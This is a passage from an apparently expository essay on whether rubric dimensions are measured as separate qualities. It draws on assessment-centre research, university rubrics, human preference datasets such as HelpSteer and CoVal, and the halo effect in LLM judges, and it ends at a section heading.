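Later researchers pooled data from many centres and fitted confirmatory models with a factor for each dimension and each exercise. Bowler and Woehr (2006) attributed 22% of the variance in ratings to dimensions, a figure that defenders of dimensions often cite. But such models often fail to reach a solution, or reach an impossible one. Dewberry objects that researchers rarely found dimension factors unless they used biased models, as Lievens and Conway did in 2001, or added arbitrary constraints, as Bowler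 and Woehr did. But a failed model is weak evidence against dimensions. *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) cites simulations in which models with dimension factors often failed even though the simulated data contained dimensions.

### Splitting a rating into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, offers a way to separate more of the influences on a rating. The analyst treats the differences between candidates' ratings as a sum of several effects and estimates the variance of each one, called a variance component. For an assessment centre, the main components are:

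- G, general performance: some candidates do better than others on every dimension in every exercise.
- D, dimension: some candidates communicate better than they plan, whatever the exercise.
- E, exercise: some candidates do better in the discussion than in the role play, on every dimension.
- C, combination: some candidates communicate especially well in the discussion, beyond what the other effects predict.
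- R, error: everything else, including disagreement between assessors.

If T is the total of the five, and errors in different ratings are unrelated, then ratings of one dimension in two exercises correlate at (G + D)/T, and ratings of two dimensions in one exercise correlate at (G + E)/T. The multitrait-multimethod comparison therefore tests whether D is larger than E.

If G is 30, D is 5, E is 35, C is 10 and R is 20 (invented values), the same dimension correlates at 0.35 across exercises, and different dimensions correlate at 0.65 within an exercise. Averaging each dimension over three exercises divides E, C and R by three and leaves G and D unchanged. The total falls from 100 to about 57, and D's share of it rises from 5% to 9%. Even with unlimited exercises, D's share could not exceed 5/35, or 14%, because averaging does not reduce G.

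Researchers have published nine such analyses of real assessment centres. Dewberry sets five aside for technical faults, such as wrongly specified models, and relies on the other four. One of them is by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2016), in *Everything that you have ever been told about assessment center ratings*. They used a Bayesian version of the method on ratings of 698 candidates for promotion in South-East Asia, and found that dimensions directly accounted for at most 1.11% of the variance. The four studies give these shares for scores that an employer has averaged over exercises to get one figure per dimension:

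| Source of variance | New Zealand retailer, 2005 | US government, 2013 | South-East Asia, 2016 | UK police, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | 32% | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Exercise | 34% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Dimension and exercise combined | not estimated | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Dimension | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Rating items | not estimated | not estimated | 1% | not estimated |
| Error | 32% | 26% | 11% | 25% |

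Adding exercises would hardly help. Even if every component except general performance and the dimension averaged out, the dimension would account for only about 2% to 6% of the variance. A candidate's "communication" score mostly measures how well that person did overall and in particular exercises.

The results come from different countries and kinds of jobs, and the centres followed recommended practice, including training assessors to use a common standard. But the four studies share some researchers. Jackson worked on three, and Dewberry co-wrote two.

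### Reliable scores for the wrong quantity

In the US government study, ratings of a dimension in one exercise had a reliability of 0.76 for a single assessor and 0.87 for two. Assessors could agree on how well someone had communicated in a role play, even though that rating gave almost no specific information about how the person would communicate elsewhere.

Whether a dimension score counts as reliable depends on which differences between candidates the analyst treats as signal. Jackson (2022), in *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance*, attributes the surprisingly high reliability of assessment centre ratings to how researchers had defined the true score. King's College London's *Helping to make HR evaluations clearer and more meaningful for employees* (2025) reports that average reliability for the 2,917 police candidates was 0.38 when the researchers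 scored them by dimension and 0.91 when they scored them by exercise. Combining the two brought no real benefit.

The table suggests an explanation for the 0.38. If general performance (36% of the variance) and the dimension (1%) are signal and everything else is noise, signal makes up 37% of the variance, close to the 0.38. Nearly all the reliable part of a police candidate's communication score would then be general performance, which is also part of the planning score.

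Employers also use dimension scores to tell people what they are good and bad at. If assessors rate both communication and planning in every exercise, subtracting a candidate's planning average from their communication average removes general performance and exercise performance. Only D, C and error remain, so the profile of strengths and weaknesses depends on the smallest components in the table and on error.

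### Whether the exercise effect is real behaviour

Lance argued in 2008 that employers should stop scoring dimensions and instead score how well people handle each exercise. Dewberry agrees, and considers it beyond reasonable doubt that assessment centres do not measure stable dimensions. Overall ratings can still predict job performance, perhaps because they capture how well people perform in general and in exercises that resemble the job.

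A large exercise component has two possible causes, though. An assessor who liked a candidate's contribution to the discussion may rate the candidate higher on every dimension, or the candidate may really have done everything better in that exercise. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary assessment centre data, particularly when a different assessor watches the candidate in each exercise.

In *Trying to understand the different pieces of the construct validity puzzle*, Lievens (2002) used scripts to control how candidates performed. Two experienced assessors helped write parts for four job candidates, which actors performed on video. Each candidate gave a sales presentation and took part in a group discussion. Two candidates performed at about the same level in both exercises, while the other two performed at different levels. For example, independent experts rated one inconsistent candidate's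 initiative at 1.8 out of 5 in the presentation and 3.4 in the discussion. Within each pair, one candidate was good at some dimensions and mediocre at others, while the other performed at about the same level on all of them.

Twenty-six psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students rated the videos. Lievens analysed each candidate separately, so a large exercise share means the candidate's ratings shifted between the two exercises.

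| Scripted candidate | Variance due to exercise | Variance due to dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent across exercises, uneven across dimensions | 3% | 31% |
| Consistent across exercises, even across dimensions | 3% | 0% |
| Inconsistent across exercises, even across dimensions | 30% | 7% |
| Inconsistent across exercises, uneven across dimensions | 9% | 16% |

The assessors mostly separated the dimensions when the scripted performance differed across them, and their ratings changed between exercises mainly when the performance changed. The exercise effect in real centres may therefore reflect real differences in behaviour to a considerable extent. Earlier work that Lievens describes supports this, because candidates' performance in exercises correlated with outside measures such as cognitive ability tests, which assessor bias alone would not explain.

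The type of rater still affected the ratings. For the consistent but uneven candidate, the exercise accounted for 16% of the variance in the students' ratings, compared with none for the psychologists and 2% for the managers, so the students saw a difference between exercises that was not in the script. The four candidates were written to illustrate four patterns, so they cannot show how common each pattern is among real applicants.

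If people really do communicate well in one setting and badly in another, their average score describes how they behaved in the exercises the employer happened to choose. An employer could define communication as that average, just as alcohol intake can be defined as the total units drunk as beer, wine and spirits. But the employer would have to justify the mix of exercises and could not expect the score to hold for a different mix.

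Some psychologists think that situations bring out different traits, so that an extravert may be talkative at a party and quiet at a funeral. That would make the combination component, C, large, as it was in the American and South-East Asian studies. Dewberry suggests that the large C came instead from those centres' incomplete design, in which assessors did not rate every dimension in every exercise. Someone who did well in one exercise therefore got higher averages only on the dimensions rated there, which looks like an uneven profile even if assessors cannot tell the dimensions apart. The argument is sound, but the police centres had the same kind of incomplete design and a combination component of only 2%, so the design cannot be the whole explanation.

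### Broader dimensions and more ratings

Hoffman and colleagues defend dimensions by grouping them into two to four broader skills. They argue that a high correlation between ratings of "analysis" and "judgement" does not mean assessors failed to tell the two apart, because both are signs of one broad skill. They tested a model that combined these skills with exercises and general performance on four samples: 1,075 candidates at a German bank, 88 at an American utility company, 359 applicants to a beverage company and 495 managers on a business course.

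In every sample, this model fitted significantly better than one with only exercises and general performance, though the size of the improvement varied. The fit index CFI was 0.99 for both models at the bank but rose from 0.83 to 0.98 at the utility company, which had the smallest sample.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that the broad dimensions helped predict managers' performance and success beyond what exercises and general performance predicted. This is harder to dismiss than earlier findings that dimension scores predict job performance. Dewberry objects to those findings because averaged scores mix dimension effects with everything else, but Hoffman and colleagues estimated the effects separately. Dewberry still objects that factor analysis cannot isolate the combination component and may count some of it as a dimension effect.

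In the generalizability studies, dimensions explain little of the variance in ratings, which leaves limited room for broad dimensions to have an effect, although those analyses may count part of what similar dimensions share as general performance. Models with broad dimensions have also been hard to reproduce. *How Different Indicator-Dimension Ratios in Assessment Center Ratings Affect Evidence* (Buckett, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes a reanalysis of 28 data sets in which such a model gave usable solutions for no more than six, while a model with only exercises and general performance did so for 17.

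Another defence of dimensions is that assessors rate each one too crudely. A single overall mark for leadership contains a lot of error, and several marks for particular behaviours should reveal the dimension more clearly. In 2013, Monahan and colleagues used several marks per dimension and found support for dimensions in two samples.

Buckett and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 213 supervisors at a South African energy and chemicals company. Assessors rated them on 7 to 16 behaviours for each dimension in each exercise, such as "analyzes and interprets information correctly". The researchers dropped poorly performing items and averaged the rest into one to four groups per dimension and exercise. The model with both dimensions and exercises produced a usable solution only with three groups, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.91. A model with exercises alone fitted better,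 but so perfectly that the researchers questioned whether it would replicate.

In an earlier step of their analysis, they used software to sort all the items for one dimension, and the items clustered by exercise. But each supervisor had a different assessor in each exercise, so some of that clustering may have come from the assessors.

### Answers to Dewberry

Ten commentaries followed Lance's article in 2008, and almost all disagreed with him. In *It Is Not Yet Time to Dismiss Dimensions in Assessment Centers*, Melchers and König accepted his description of the evidence as very accurate but rejected his proposal to give up dimensions. They and other commentators blamed the findings on badly designed centres, poorly chosen dimensions, single-item ratings and unreliable assessors. Dewberry, writing after this exchange, replies that the later studies included well-designed centres, sensible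 dimensions, multiple items and reliable assessors, and still found almost no dimension variance.

Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to Dewberry in the same journal, which often prints commentaries on its main articles. RePEc, an index of research papers, lists titles from the journal's issues up to September 2026, and none is a reply to him.

The closest thing to a reply is a paper by Nottingham and Rupp in the same special issue. They propose inclusive leadership as a new dimension and expect it to add to what overall ratings predict. Jackson, Blair and Ingold contrast the two papers in *Assessment centers*, their introduction to the issue. Nottingham and Rupp do not show that assessors can measure the new dimension across exercises, so their proposal does not rebut his article. Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, who combined Bayesian generalizability analyses of several samples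 in *What do assessment center ratings reflect?*, say the question has remained controversial for decades.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of statistical method matters less than the dispute implies. Jackson reanalysed ratings of 214 managers with both generalizability theory and factor analysis and got comparable results. If the two methods can agree on the same data, the gap between Bowler and Woehr's 22% and the later 1% or 2% probably comes more from which effects each model included, and whether it used single or averaged ratings, than from the choice of method.

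### One rubric for every university course

The VALUE rubrics extend the idea to students' coursework. Their developers call the critical thinking rubric transdisciplinary because, they argue, good inquiry shares common features in every field. The rubric has five dimensions, including the use of evidence and attention to context and assumptions, each with four levels. Assessors can apply it to a history essay or a biology report.

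The assignment limits what those readers can see. Suppose a biology lecturer asks students to report an experiment but not to question its assumptions. The rubric's instructions encourage readers to give a zero to work below the lowest level, so a student may get a zero for context and assumptions without having had a reason to discuss them. A history student whose essay question mentions rival interpretations will do better on that dimension, even if the two students think equally critically. A college that compares its biology and history students' scores is therefore also comparing their assignments. The rubric's makers say that it suits many kinds of assignment, and suggest ones in which students analyse texts, data or issues.

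Agreement between readers cannot settle this. Two readers who both give the biology report a zero agree about that report, but this doesn't show what its author would have written for another assignment. If each student submits only one piece of work, the exercise component can't be separated from general performance, and the combination component can't be separated from the dimension component. In the US government study, merging the combination and dimension components would have raised the latter from 2% to 17%. Even if readers agreed closely and the dimensions appeared distinct, the college would not know whether the scores described its students or their assignments. To find out, it would need work from the same students on several assignments, preferably in more than one subject.

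Sadler points out that readers often have to decide for themselves what counts as a high level. This matters more when a rubric is used across subjects, because a chemist and a philosopher may have formed their standards from very different student work.

The guidance for the VALUE rubrics advises users to translate them for each discipline, which is a partial concession that fixed rubrics may not mean the same thing across disciplines. Translation should help a philosophy department judge its own students, but it also gives the philosophers and the chemists different rubrics. A college that wants to compare the two departments then has to show that a 3 on one version means the same as a 3 on the other.

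### From candidates to AI systems

An evaluator can run the same comparison on AI systems by treating each system as a candidate and each task as an exercise. If completeness scores on legal answers predict completeness scores on bug fixes no better than they predict style scores on bug fixes, the evaluator has no evidence that completeness is a separate quality that systems carry from task to task. A leaderboard based on average completeness would then mostly reflect general performance.

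A large task effect would not by itself discredit the rubric. If developers trained one system heavily on code and another on conversation, the first may really write more correct, complete and concise code, just as candidates may really behave differently across exercises. But a rater who likes everything about one system's code could produce the same scores.

People evaluating AI systems can tell these causes apart more easily than employers can. A job candidate usually does each exercise once, so the exercise effect includes chance variation from that occasion, whereas a system can answer 50 prompts for each task. The system's outputs also stay the same, so different raters can score different dimensions of the same output. This keeps one rater's general impression from affecting the scores on every dimension, which is a known risk with LLM judges.

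Evaluators could also adapt Lievens's use of scripts by preparing legal answers, bug fixes and short stories, some that experts consider complete but badly written and others well written but incomplete. If a judge separates the two faults in the legal answers but not in the stories, the problem is in the judging, because the evaluator deliberately kept the faults separate in both.

Dewberry's point about incomplete designs applies to benchmarks. If evaluators score conciseness only on coding and legal prompts, and style only on legal and creative ones, a system that does well on every aspect of coding tasks will appear concise but lacking in style. Comparing its dimension averages avoids this problem only if evaluators score every dimension on every task.

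The figure of 1% or 2% does not transfer to rubrics for tasks as different as writing a poem and fixing a bug. Leadership and communication are loosely defined, whereas an evaluator can often check whether a program is correct by running it. But the exercises in an assessment centre all imitate parts of one job, so they have much more in common than a poem and a bug fix do.

This research also does not show whether assessors mark more severely in some exercises than in others. The variance components describe differences between candidates, so, like correlations, they stay the same if assessors mark everyone half a point lower in one exercise. A dimension could pass the multitrait-multimethod comparison for every pair of tasks and still have average scores that are not comparable across tasks.

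## Human ratings of generated text and the collection of preferences

Researchers who asked people to rate computer-written text often did not define the qualities being rated, whereas assessment centres that follow recommended practice train their assessors to apply a common standard. In 2020, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluations of computer-written text. They found more than 200 terms for the qualities being rated, and 279 of 478 evaluation questions came without a definition.

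### One name, several qualities

Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *Taxonomy of Quality Criteria for Comparable and Repeatable Evaluation of NLP Systems* (2024) that names and definitions still differed so widely that it was often unclear whether two evaluations had assessed the same thing. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), Belz, Mille and Thomson warn that experiments using the same name, such as "fluency", may have evaluated different aspects of a text. Their taxonomy gives each quality a standard name and definition so that researchers can state which one they mean. They call these qualities criteria, but most are dimensions in the sense used here.

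QCET has 111 entries at its most detailed level. It sorts them partly by whether the rater judges the text on its own or compares it with the input, a target text, or an outside standard such as the facts.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses the QCET taxonomy to survey what researchers evaluate. LLMs extracted details from 14,171 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and the team analysed the 3,334 papers on generating text such as summaries, translations and dialogue. The extraction produced 7,418 differently worded criterion names, and an LLM matched each one to an entry in QCET. The team added six entries for qualities it lacked, including empathy, creativity and whether a refusal is appropriate. Two annotators checked a sample of 155 matches and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

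The matches show that one word can call for different comparisons. "Completeness" was matched to "absence of omissions", which QCET treats as a comparison with the input. This works for a summary, which a rater can check against the article. But a tenant's question about an eviction notice doesn't list the legal exceptions that a complete reply must cover, so the rater has to compare the reply with the law.

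Yang and colleagues found that papers on dialogue and papers on summarisation tend to use the same default measures. Both use coherence, fluency and relevance, alongside general-purpose automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text. Some criteria are more typical of one task, such as engagingness for dialogue and avoiding repetition for summaries, but researchers rarely paired these with an equally task-specific metric.

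The meta-analysis shows that different tasks use the same criterion names, but it can't show whether those names mean the same thing. The LLM saw only each criterion's name, not its definition or the rest of the paper. If one team used "coherence" for logical order and another used it for a steady tone, both ended up under the same entry. The matching also merged some names that a rater might want to separate, such as "faithfulness" and "instruction-following", which both went under consistency with the input. A summary can be faithful to an article and still ignore a request for three sentences.

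### Whether experts keep four dimensions apart

Even when dimensions have clear names, raters may not treat them as separate. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The analysis resembles the one for assessment centres, with experts in place of exercises. If raters treat the dimensions as separate, two experts' ratings of coherence should correlate more strongly than one expert's ratings of coherence and relevance.

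Different experts' coherence ratings correlated with each other (0.69 to 0.81 by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation) only slightly more strongly than each expert's own ratings of coherence and relevance did (0.65 to 0.71). The first expert's fluency ratings, however, correlated more strongly with the second expert's relevance ratings (0.74) than with any other expert's fluency ratings (at most 0.63).

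Xiao and colleagues then fitted a factor model with thresholds, using one latent variable for each of the four dimensions. The model fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.999 and an RMSEA of 0.047. The latent variables for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, so they shared about 74% of their variance. The other pairs correlated at 0.51 to 0.68. The good fit is weak evidence that the experts distinguished four qualities, because a model with two nearly identical latent variables can also fit well.

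Summaries that select the right content may also tend to be better organised, or raters may have based both scores on a single judgement. Xiao and colleagues recommend revisiting the definitions and guidelines, and checking whether the dimensions can be distinguished on the test set. Scripted summaries, like the scripted candidates in Lievens's study, could help show which explanation is right.

How strictly the experts rated also depended on the dimension. The estimated thresholds imply that the third expert gave a 5 for coherence to about 9% of the summaries, while the other two gave it to 34% and 38%. For consistency, the third expert was the most generous, giving a 5 to about 89% of the summaries, compared with 86% for each of the others.

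This evidence all comes from one dataset and one task, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere, even for other summaries. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of ratings from 2004 in which a summary's language quality was almost uncorrelated with how well it covered its source. Good language was still a precondition for high coverage, a relationship that the correlation doesn't capture. The older study used different systems, raters and dimensions, any of which could explain why its result differs from the 0.86. Gehrmann and colleagues also warn that researchers implicitly assume that lessons from evaluating summaries and translations apply to other tasks.

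### Agreement in the HelpSteer datasets

Chatbot developers need human judgements on many kinds of prompt to train reward models. A reward model predicts how people would judge an answer, and its predictions serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA has published the HelpSteer series of datasets for this purpose.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was poor at first and improved a great deal. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

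| Dimension | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Part of the improvement came from clearer instructions, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. The rest came from selecting which annotations to keep. The team kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most on each answer, dropped people who often disagreed with the others, and removed prompts with wide disagreement about helpfulness. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

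This selection makes the final figures hard to interpret as evidence of a shared meaning. Someone who always took "helpful" to mean kind would disagree with annotators who took it to mean accurate, and the procedure might drop that person as unreliable. Agreement on coherence stayed low partly because the answers averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left few real differences for annotators to agree about.

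### How closely each dimension tracks helpfulness

The team also compared HelpSteer2 with its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023). The older prompts came from business uses such as summarising documents or extracting facts from them, while most of the newer ones came from people's conversations with ChatGPT. The first two columns of figures below are the correlations Wang and colleagues report. The last two show the average rise in helpfulness for each extra point on the dimension, calculated from the paper's correlations and standard deviations.

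| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rise per point, HelpSteer | Rise per point, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Coherence was less correlated with helpfulness in the newer, conversational data than in the business data, but each point of coherence went with a larger rise in helpfulness. The correlation fell because nearly all the conversational answers were coherent, which is also the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. They take the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these qualities influenced annotators less. The rise in helpfulness per point supports this for verbosity but not for complexity.

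A correlation between a dimension and overall quality therefore can't by itself show how much annotators care about that dimension in a given domain. The rise per point is a better measure, but it doesn't hold the other dimensions constant. The two datasets also used different models, annotators and quality checks, so the difference in figures may not come from the prompts.

### From scores to choices

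For a later release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators who had scored both answers also had to choose between them. They had six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and none was a tie. They could also declare both answers invalid, and they wrote a short justification. Agreement on the raw choices was 0.489, measured by kappa. Keeping the three most similar choices for each pair and removing pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and then removing pairs whose average was zero raised it to 0.878.

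Annotators' preferences closely followed the scores, correlating at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness between the two answers. Annotators also showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so their choices reflected differences that the scores missed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a much looser connection between ratings and choices. They had 33 students on a computer science course judge answers to 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset. The students rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the two answers to each prompt. Agreement between annotators was about the same in both formats (a kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices). But annotators' choices correlated at only 0.55 with the differences between their own ratings of the two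 answers, and excluding the most disputed cases raised this only to 0.59. Few of the cases that strongly divided annotators in one format also divided them in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of one thing, but random error could produce a similar result. Each student did each format only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been if they had rated twice in the same format. NVIDIA's methods favored the higher figure it reported, because annotators chose right after scoring and the team averaged and filtered their answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left the students to interpret "quality" themselves.

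### Reasons for choices in four domains

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the choices to four domains and 40,476 pairs of answers. They required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics (STEM), software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. Annotators again justified each choice in a sentence or two, and the team counted how many justifications contained words associated with each dimension.

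| | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on choices (kappa) | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| Justifications with correctness words | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Justifications with coherence words | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
| Justifications with verbosity words | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Justifications with complexity words | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |

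The similar kappas are weak evidence that annotators found every domain equally easy to judge. Before calculating the kappas, the team applied the same filter to all four domains, removing pairs on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely. If annotators disagreed more about stories than about physics, the filter would have removed more story pairs, and agreement on the remaining pairs could still be similar in both domains. The kappas before filtering, or the share of pairs removed in each domain, would be better evidence.

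The words in the justifications suggest that correctness decides more choices in STEM than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute this to facts mattering more in STEM and code than in tasks such as writing a story. That is plausible, but the word counts can't establish it. Annotators may mention correctness more often because the answers differ more in correctness, even if they give it the same weight. The list of correctness words includes "error", "missing" and "understand", and a programmer might use any of these to describe what a program does. Multilingual justifications were also much shorter, so they had room for fewer words of every kind.

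The team suggests that the instructions also explain part of the pattern. Annotators of code had to check whether the program had enough comments and followed established coding styles, which may be why these annotators wrote about length and complexity more often. Guidelines can therefore change which qualities count in one domain even when the list of dimensions stays the same.

Other parts of the guidelines treated all domains alike. Annotators were to base their preference mainly on helpfulness, then on correctness and completeness, then on coherence and clarity. They could normally use length and complexity of language only to break ties. Correctness and completeness shared a single score, so we can't tell from these data whether the meaning of completeness changes between domains. Annotators were also to skip requests for legal, medical or financial advice, which rules out questions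 like the tenant's.

The annotators also came from different contractors, one for general, STEM and code prompts and another for multilingual prompts. In the first three domains, most verdicts clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while the multilingual verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers therefore more alike. If training explains the difference, "better" would mean a smaller difference in quality for code prompts than for multilingual ones.

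### One set of weights for two tasks

Suppose overall preference depends only on accuracy and warmth. For code, people weight accuracy at 0.9 and warmth at 0.1. For a condolence message, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Response P is one point more accurate than response Q and one point less warm, so P's lead over Q is the weight on accuracy minus the weight on warmth.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | P's lead over Q | Winner |
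|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | P |
| Condolence | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | Q |
| Averaged weights | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.1 | P |

A reward model with the averaged weights picks P in both tasks. That choice is right for code but wrong for condolence, even though the annotators within each task agree perfectly on what they want. A point of accuracy or warmth means the same in both tasks, but the overall judgement combines those points differently in each.

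More data would not correct the error if the model kept one set of weights. The mix of prompts determines which task the model gets wrong. If a share c of the training prompts is code, P's lead under the averaged weights is 1.4c − 0.6, which is positive when code makes up more than about 43% of the prompts. Below that share, the model picks Q in both tasks and recommends the warmer but less accurate program.

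The usual way to train a reward model on choices is the Bradley–Terry method, which turns P's lead of d over Q into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people prefer P. In the example, P wins 69% of the comparisons for code and 35% of those for condolence, or about 52% over an equal mix of the two. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that people were almost indifferent between P and Q, when they clearly prefer P for code and Q for condolence.

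Real reward models need not make this mistake, because they read the prompt as well as the answer and can learn that condolences should be warm. The risk is greatest when a developer combines dimension scores using one fixed set of weights, or when the training data contain few prompts of some kind. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues avoided fixed weights by training a model on helpfulness scores alone. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 92.4 for a model trained on all five dimensions. But each annotator still weighs the dimensions mentally before giving a helpfulness score, and nobody records how.

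*HelpSteer2* points out that, for a model trained only on choices, shifting its scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes none of its predicted choices. The choices show which of two poems or which of two programs people prefer, but not whether the poem is better than the program. A developer who compares such a model's average scores across tasks is therefore comparing numbers that the training never placed on a common scale.

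### Preferences that may not exist

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators, unlike the people in the example, often don't know what they want. Training on human feedback assumes that people have a preference between answers, that the task captures it, and that combining many annotators' responses recovers it. Much recent research is about the last assumption, specifically how to represent people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should check the first two before debating how to combine responses.

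One classification divides annotators' responses into four types. Some annotators have no view and answer because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot. Some responses result from a measurement fault, such as a misread question, and the rest reflect genuine preferences. Developers should exclude or discount responses from annotators who have no view, whereas a real difference in values might justify giving different users different answers.

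To see how common inconsistency is, researchers looked for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of very similar material scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same was true of 36% of 673 pairs, although the prompts in these pairs were less alike.

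Forty-four of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of these to annotators having no view and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, and the researchers inferred the causes from the content without asking the annotators.

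The causes of inconsistent scores varied with the kind of prompt. Those for generic exchanges all fell into the no-view category, while those for questions about values mostly looked like preferences built on the spot. If this holds more widely, a single dimension could measure something fairly stable in one task and very little in another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

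Inconsistency can also change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards leniency. The rating scale may contribute to this, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. We don't yet know whether excluding inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

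Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They also argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because such models treat every deviation as a noisy reading of a real preference, which is wrong if a person has none.

Their experiments show that some judgements are unsettled, but they don't test whether annotators interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect such differences. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis might, but it would need several items for each quality, which preference datasets seldom include.

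### Criteria that raters write themselves

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 participants from 19 countries what they wanted from answers to prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The team also produced a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

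The team then ran a second study, on 140 of the prompts, to test whether the criteria predicted people's choices. Each of 982 people saw up to 20 prompts and ranked three answers to each one: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally more helpful and clear. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result was similar for the 297 people who had taken no part in the first study and for those who had helped write the criteria. Larger gaps in score predicted choices better. The scores put about 75% of the pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking.

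The criteria predicted the choices of newcomers who had seen neither the prompts nor the criteria, which would not have happened if people had made up all their preferences on the spot. CoVal is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ghafouri and colleagues, which they do not hold themselves. But 60% is only modestly better than guessing, so many individual choices may still be unsettled or rest on different values. Averaging removes some of that variation, which may be why the scores matched the crowd better than they matched individuals. The prompts were also synthetic and chosen because they involve values, so the result may not carry over to requests for code.

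CoVal provides little support for fixed dimensions because its criteria change with each prompt. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the short list of criteria includes giving statistics from real trials. For a parent who wants to discuss beliefs about being gay with their child, it includes encouraging an expression of unconditional love. These two lists resemble the weights on accuracy and warmth in the invented example.

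The longer lists show that people can also disagree about what a single prompt requires. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria that participants rated favourably included leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and explaining the relevant Islamic context. Under a fixed rubric, supporters of the first criterion could call an answer without religion complete, while supporters of the second could mark it down for an omission.

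## Whether LLM judges keep rubric dimensions apart

An LLM judge that scores work on five rubric dimensions may base all five scores on a single overall judgement. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters, whose general impression of a piece of work influences how they score its separate qualities. Checking for this effect comes before comparing tasks, because a dimension that has no separate meaning within one task can't keep its meaning in another.

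Suppose a judge likes a reply about an eviction notice and therefore marks it as correct, complete and well written. The completeness score then measures how much the judge liked the reply. If the judge scores poems the same way, an evaluator who compares average completeness across the two tasks is comparing the judge's overall impressions. An invariance test on the five scores would miss this because the impression affects them all alike. The multitrait-multimethod comparison used for assessment centres could reveal it.

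### Five verdicts and an overall verdict

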